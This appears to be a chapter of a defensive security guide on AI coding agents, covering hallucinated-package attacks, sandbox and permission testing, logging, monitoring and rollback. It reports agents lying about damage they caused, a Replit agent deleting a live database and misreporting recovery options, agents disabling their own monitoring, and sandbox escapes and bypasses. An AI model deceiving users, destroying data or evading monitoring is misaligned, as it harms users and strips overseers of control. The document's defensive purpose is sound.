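Models sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who publishes malware under the invented name can infect anyone who follows the model's suggestion. This technique is known as slopsquatting. PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, don't review first-time uploads.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models invent package names. He gave 39,969 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, which produced 199,840 usable records. He looked up each package name in the live registries with two independent methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. That is close to the 5.2% average that an earlier study found for commercial models in 2024. Open models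 have improved far more, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for the one in Churilov's test.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' products by uploading one package under one of those names. But few people seem to have registered such names so far. About 1% of the invented names gained a real package within six months. The rate was the same for names on a list Churilov had accidentally left public and for names he had never published.

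If 4% of package mentions are invented and 1% of invented names get registered, roughly 4 in 10,000 mentions would lead to a package that someone created afterwards. Most of these packages might be harmless, but attackers would presumably choose the names that models repeat most often, which would make the true figure higher. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

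If a model invents a package name that doesn't exist, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. An invented name that does exist is more dangerous, so checking whether a package exists is a weak defence. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of coding models that run on the user's own computer, a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names as probably invented. Half of those were missing from PyPI, and the other half existed but had suspicious details. Some closely resembled the names of real projects. For example, Python programs import the image library scikit-image as `skimage`, but a package registered as `skimage` may be a different package.

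A company can instead let agents install only from a list of packages it has already checked. Projects can also keep a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package, so that later installations get the same code. Neither helps the developer decide whether to add a package in the first place. In the running example, the developer could compare the package's name with the one given in the official documentation of the library the test needs.

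### Tests, scanners and reviewers

A test checks only the inputs that somebody thought of. If the failing test in the example passes after the agent's edit, that is good evidence that the original fault is gone, but weak evidence that the code is secure, because an attacker will look for inputs that nobody tested.

Fuzz testing goes further by feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. No one has to specify the right answer, since a program should never crash. But many serious faults don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break the unwritten rules for how software should work. For example, an online shop may show one customer another's orders without producing an error. Automated tools rarely detect such bugs. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest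 methods worked best.

Human reviewers can in principle catch anything, including a change that makes no sense, but the evidence that they catch security problems in agents' code is poor. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers trusted generated code too much, skipped careful review and rated it as more secure than code written by people. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests that attracted no discussion, and found that whether maintainers accepted them did not depend on their effect on security. This is only limited evidence against reviewers, because 98.53% of those pull requests left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, so maintainers had few effects to react to.

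All three checks are worth having because they tend to miss different things. For example, a tired colleague may overlook a flaw that a scanner could catch, but may also know that customers should never see each other's orders. Code that passes all three checks may still be unsafe.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A formal model defines the effect of each instruction. The author, who may be a language model, then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

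A model doesn't have to be trustworthy if a proof checker verifies its output. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a model can produce nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is therefore inside the trusted computing base, and the model is outside it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the checker only has to verify the proof it receives rather than decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. However, the checker won't approve a safe program if nobody finds a proof.

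In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Some libraries needed repairs before Claude could prove anything about them. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzz-testing project, which already had small test programs that pass generated input to each library. Claude proved that 239 of these programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

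Fuzz testing cannot establish this, because there are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, and a 64 MB file is millions of times longer than ten bytes.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions, which leave a good deal outside the proof.

| What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| The 239 test programs | Parts of the libraries that these programs never call |
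| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | Wrong answers, and any other bug that doesn't cause one of these |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors | The same code compiled for other processors, or running in several threads at once |
| A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Any difference between the model and a real computer |

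Anthropic and Theorem worked on the compiled programs rather than the source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, sees this as an advantage because nobody has to trust the compiler. But the trusted computing base still includes the models of the processor and Linux, and he considers it huge even so. He also objects to the phrase "formally verified software" because a proof establishes only particular properties.

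*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People therefore have to examine about one line for every 250 that the agents wrote, although 26,000 lines of formal definitions is still a lot to read carefully. The proofs concern stronger properties than the absence of crashes, such as whether past messages stay secret after an attacker steals a key. However, they cover only a program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

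The specification is now the weakest part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote it as a statement about whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement never applies, and a checker will accept it as true. A software specification could be empty in the same way, for instance if it required data to be protected only under conditions that never occur.

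Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise a specification needs, but their figures come from other researchers. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original claim. In another, models wrote formal descriptions of existing systems that scored almost 100% for syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

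Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this difficulty because the OSS-Fuzz test programs already defined what counted as a failure, and almost every program should meet that standard. The same approach would suit a component that reads files from strangers. It would help less with the failing test, which specifies the right result for only one input. To replace that test with a proof, the developer would have to specify the right result for every input, which nobody has done for most software.

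## Testing the controls, keeping records and undoing damage

Few companies can prove that an agent's limits hold, so most have to test them. The basic method is to attempt each forbidden action and confirm that it fails. For the coding agent in the running example, a tester could put a file with a made-up password outside the project folder and try to read it from inside the sandbox, then try to change a Git hook, write to the home folder, and connect to an unapproved website.

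The tester should run these attempts as an ordinary script, without the model. If the tester asks the agent to read the password and it declines, the model behaved well on that occasion, but the sandbox might still have allowed the read.

Testers should also check that the same attempts succeed outside the sandbox. Otherwise a connection may have failed because the website was down, and the test would not show whether the sandbox works.

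Testers have to try each action through every tool the agent has. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 77 of them, the misuse happened partly because rules on the harness's built-in tools did not cover the shell. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could still print it with a shell command.

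A tester also needs to check what happens after the sandbox blocks a command. Some harnesses offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex commands with hidden side effects, it hit a sandbox restriction and asked the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The permission request showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

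Shared services need their own tests. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got out through a service that made requests for them. A tester should therefore check whether the package service accepts requests for things other than packages.

Ready-made tests exist for some of these controls. Rashidi describes SandboxEval, which runs untrusted code and checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. Another, SandboxEscapeBench, adds known weaknesses to containers, including configuration mistakes and excessive privileges. Capable models could find and exploit them, so a careless setting may be enough to let an agent out of a well-made container.

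### When to test again

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. An update to the harness, a new add-on or another approved domain can open a previously blocked route, so the team should rerun all the tests after each change. This takes little effort if the tests are scripted.

Rashidi traces several kinds of failure to software that checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. In one such failure, a permission the agent needed for part of a task remains valid after that part ends. The tester can check for this in the running example by trying to download another package after step 5, when the network should be off again.

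Anthropic points out that a company can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval. It recommends trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little damage. The tool may behave differently a month later, so the limits placed on it matter more than its first test.

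### Boundary failures and bad replies

The Pwn2Own hacking contest pays prizes for boundary failures, so it had to define them precisely. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) summarises the rules for coding agents. An entry had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent during a common coding task, using something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository. The rules excluded jailbreaks and model outputs that crossed no security boundary, and attacks that worked only in modes without permission checks.

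By this standard, a false pull request description is a bad reply. If text in the repository gets the agent to read a file that the sandbox should have hidden, that is a boundary failure. Better training may reduce bad replies, but a company has to fix a boundary failure by changing the software or its settings.

According to Rashidi, one contestant won $40,000 for exploiting Codex through a single bug in how it handled special characters in its input, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities the companies already knew about. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in all three products to overpowered developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users.

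The contest's definition is too narrow for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. Many users skip permission checks, and the contest did not cover the modes that let them do so. An agent can also cause serious harm without crossing any boundary, for instance by deleting project files it has permission to edit. The company should count that as a failure too, though the fix is to narrow the agent's permissions or provide a way to restore the files.

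### What researchers have not compared

A company choosing between controls will find little research that compares them. Rashidi's July 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation, such as sandboxes, and six on access control, such as revocable permissions. None of them tested both kinds of system on the same benchmark, so a company can't tell from these papers which kind would stop more attacks or how much it would gain by using both.

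Most of the papers tested defences against attacks that their own authors had designed. One access-control system, the Open Agent Passport, cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. This is a good result, but different attacks might have produced a different one. Rashidi suggests running both kinds of system against existing attack collections, including the command-list bypasses that ShellSieve found.

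The papers also left out mistakes in writing the policy. Rashidi thinks these may cause at least as much risk as enforcement failures, since someone in a hurry may grant broad access instead of taking the time to write narrow rules. The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence for this. In one, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

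If the tester copies the list of forbidden actions from the policy file, any action the policy omits will go untested, and the tests will pass despite the gap. Someone other than the policy's author should write the tests' list, starting from the task and the damage the company wants to prevent.

Rashidi's survey was not exhaustive, so some comparisons may exist in papers it missed. Eight of its 17 categories contain only one paper.

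### What Codex records

Tests can't cover everything an agent might do, so a company also needs a record of what the agent did. Ordinary system logs can show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect to a server, but not what the user asked for or why the agent ran a command.

OpenAI describes five kinds of event that Codex can add:

- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse a tool call
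- the results of tool calls
- the use of MCP servers
- connections that the network proxy allowed or blocked

Suppose a security program reports that a developer's computer contacted an unfamiliar server. An investigator can see in the Codex log that the developer asked the agent to fix a failing test, that the agent tried to install a package, and whether anyone approved the connection.

At OpenAI, an AI agent reads the log around each alert and passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the event was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something more serious. OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts people, and adjusts the settings accordingly.

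These logs are sensitive because prompts and tool results can contain private code or passwords. The investigating agent also reads text an attacker may have written, so it needs narrow permissions like any other agent.

A record is much more reliable if the harness or operating system writes it than if the agent does. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and lied about what had happened in 11%. In one case, the agent said "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

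### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to watch for suspicious programs. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine to isolate it from the host computer, so EDR software on the host detects only a single process and can't inspect the programs inside.

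Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs only after the fact, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. If an agent starts copying customer files at noon and the administrator collects the logs that evening, the administrator may be able to use them to establish what happened, but not to prevent it.

Code in a process sandbox runs on the host's kernel, so EDR software can generally observe it. A company that needs both a virtual machine and live monitoring has to send events out of the virtual machine as they happen, or monitor the virtual machine's network traffic from outside.

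### Logs full of permitted actions

Even a complete log may contain nothing that looks wrong. Anthropic says that if a hostile web page causes an agent to send data through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The theft through Cowork's approved domain was one example.

Codex can also log tool results, which makes an investigation more likely to succeed because the attacker's text may be in one of them. But someone still has to suspect the call and check the log. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this adds delay and misses some attacks.

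Software can also compare an agent's actions with its usual behavior. Rashidi reports that one such system, Agent-Sentry, stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded in two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. At that rate, a company running 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have about 49 false alarms daily.

### Keeping the agent away from its monitor

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring in two recent incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

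An agent must not be able to change how it is monitored. The harness should immediately send each event to a separate server, where the agent lacks permission to edit or delete it. The settings that turn logging on should be stored outside the project and be read-only for the agent. OpenAI lets administrators enforce some Codex settings that users can't override, which is useful because an agent often runs with its user's permissions.

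If the monitoring code is part of the program the agent is editing, making it read-only may block legitimate work, so a person should approve any changes to that code instead. The server should also raise an alarm if an agent is working but no events arrive, because a disabled monitor sends no warning.

Monitoring may also be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a service that watches agents built on its models, warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a problem. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done. OpenAI advises developers to keep the records, avoid retrying automatically, and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was meant to do.

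### Snapshots of files and memory

The simplest way to undo damage on a computer is to restore a snapshot of an earlier state. Agents complicate this because files and running programs depend on each other. If a snapshot resets the files but leaves a program running, the program may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves an agent's files and memory together. To save the files, it makes the current layer read-only and puts an empty layer on top to hold later changes. To save the memory, it has the agent's process copy itself and freezes the copy. It goes back by switching to the old layers and starting a new process from the frozen copy. This is fast because each step usually changes little. In the researchers' measurements, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the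 files.

| Sandbox | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms, or 9.29 ms if the frozen copy is no longer in memory |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. It was built for training and for searches in which an agent tries many solutions and keeps returning to earlier ones. In such searches, it cut the share of time spent managing saved states from 39–51% to 1–2%. A developer fixing one test would hardly notice the difference, because saving once before the task takes about a second even with the slowest of the three.

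DeltaBox is also faster partly because it saves less. The other two save a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox leaves out the kernel and any files outside the task's repository. A package the agent installed elsewhere on the machine could therefore survive a rollback.

### Deciding when to go back

A snapshot is useful only if someone notices the damage in time. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) automates the decision to restore it by treating each command as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The sandbox runs harmless commands, blocks those on a list of destructive commands, and copies the project before running the rest. It then restores the copy if the command reports an error, or deletes the copy if the command reports success.

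In Yan's tests, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and restored the project after all 20 failures. With samples this small, a sandbox that failed 10% of the time would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Yan says installing a package took 14.5% longer, but the reported times rose from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%.

The larger problem is that harmful commands often succeed. If the agent deletes the wrong folder and the command reports no error, this sandbox discards the only remaining copy. Yan's method protects against accidents such as half-finished installations, but it needs another check to catch mistaken commands that run without error.

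Zhong and colleagues leave the decision to the agent and the user. Their system, YoloFS, is a layer between the agent and the computer's files. It stages every change, so the agent sees the new version while the real files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes or alter the access rules.

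The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. YoloFS still kept those changes staged for the user to review.

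Those three cases depend on a user who reads the list of changes carefully, and people often approve dangerous commands. The test projects also had only 10–41 lines of code, which made missing files easy to spot. Still, a list of deleted files is much easier to judge than a command, and the user has to read it only once. On 112 routine tasks, using YoloFS left Claude Code's success rate about the same (99%, versus 98% without it) and cut interruptions to the user by more than half.

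Git already lets developers review and reverse changes, but it doesn't save files that the developer has told it to ignore or anything outside the repository, and an agent may be able to delete Git's records. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified, the harm reached beyond the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully reverse. Public reports probably overstate this share, since people are more likely to write about a serious loss than about a file they quickly restored.

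### What nobody can restore

Restoring a snapshot of the developer's computer does not affect copies of the data that have already reached someone else. Different effects of running code need different remedies, and some effects cannot be remedied.

| What the agent did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a local file | Restore a snapshot or discard the staged change | Loss of any work since the snapshot |
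| Deleted data in a remote database | Restore a backup, or cancel during a grace period | Changes since the backup, and the outage |
| Started a cloud server | Send a request to shut it down | The cost so far |
| Made a payment | Ask for a refund | Fees, delay, and the risk of refusal |
| Sent a message | Send a correction | The recipient may already have acted on it |
| Leaked a password | Replace the password | Anything an attacker did before then |
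| Leaked personal data | None | Copies that the company doesn't control |

Reading a secret also can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file for the first time, but it lets the agent make changes that are reviewed afterwards.

Shutting down the cloud server is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Yan suggests that future sandboxes should store the compensating action for every request they permit. This would work for some services, but a company has to write and test each compensating action, and the agent's credential may lack permission to carry it out.

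The alternative is to wait before doing anything irreversible. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that keeps file changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the whole task before releasing any of them. The condition for a task *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

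*C* stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. *E* is the outside effects, and *W* and *D* are the files written and deleted. Cordon may complete the task only if the task satisfies *C*, the outside effects are still pending, and the file changes can still be undone.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In the paper's example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is reasonable, but the key may end up in the chat. Cordon records that the message came from the logs, much as an information-flow label would.

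In 45 risky workflows, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before release, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. Cordon was designed for failures that develop over several steps, so it should do well on workflows of that kind. A company's own tasks may include fewer such workflows.

An outbox also can't hold a request if the agent needs the reply to continue. In the running example, Cordon could hold the pull request until the end because nothing later in the task depends on it, but it couldn't hold the package download because the next step runs the package. A download changes nothing on the remote service, though, so there is less reason to delay it.

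### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company, deleted data from user Jason Lemkin's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work. But Lemkin recovered the data manually, and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had been working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but could still delete live production data. The company responded by automatically separating development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is the most important fix, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even when it makes a mistake.

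Lemkin might have lost the data by believing the agent. Before an accident happens, a team should learn how to restore its database and write the steps down where people can find them, so that nobody has to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

Backups also need protection from the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as its live data, and that the agent's token worked across environments. In a separate loss on Amazon's cloud, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes a deletion request that removed the snapshots along with the database. Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that the owner couldn't see. A company can't count on that, so it should keep at least one backup under an account that the agent can't use.

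### Acceptance checklist for the failing test

Before letting the coding agent work on real projects, the team could run the checks below on a test repository with made-up secrets. It should repeat them after every change to the harness, sandbox, policy or add-ons. The step numbers refer to the running example.

| Control | Evidence that it works | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read secrets | Reading a made-up password fails through the shell and the built-in tools, but works outside the sandbox | The made-up password appears in a log, a patch or network traffic |
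| The agent can write only where the task requires | Writes to the home folder, Git hooks and agent settings fail | Any other file changes during a task |
| Tests run without a network | Connections fail in steps 2 and 6, both directly and through the proxy | The firewall records a connection during a test run |
| The package service only delivers packages | A download works in step 5 and fails afterwards; uploads and requests for other sites always fail | The service's log contains a request for anything else |
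| The token can only propose a change | Attempts to merge or to write to the main branch fail, and the token stops working after the task | A change reaches the main branch without approval |
| Project settings wait for the trust prompt | A harmless hook in the test repository doesn't run until the developer accepts | A process from the project starts before then |
| The agent can't change its limits or its monitoring | Attempts to edit the policy, harness settings and log fail | Settings differ from the approved version, or events stop arriving while the agent works |
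| Someone approves each new package | The agent stops when the task needs an unlisted package | The package list has an entry that nobody approved |
| A colleague approves the exact change | Uploading another version cancels the approval | The merged version has a different hash from the approved one |
| The log is complete | Every command in a trial task appears with its approval and result | A file changes with no matching tool call |
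| The team can restore the project | After deliberate damage, the restored files have the same hashes as the originals | Files differ, or a package from the failed task is still there |
| Backups are out of the agent's reach | The agent's credentials can't delete a backup, and the team has restored one on another machine | A restore fails, or nobody has tried one since the last change |
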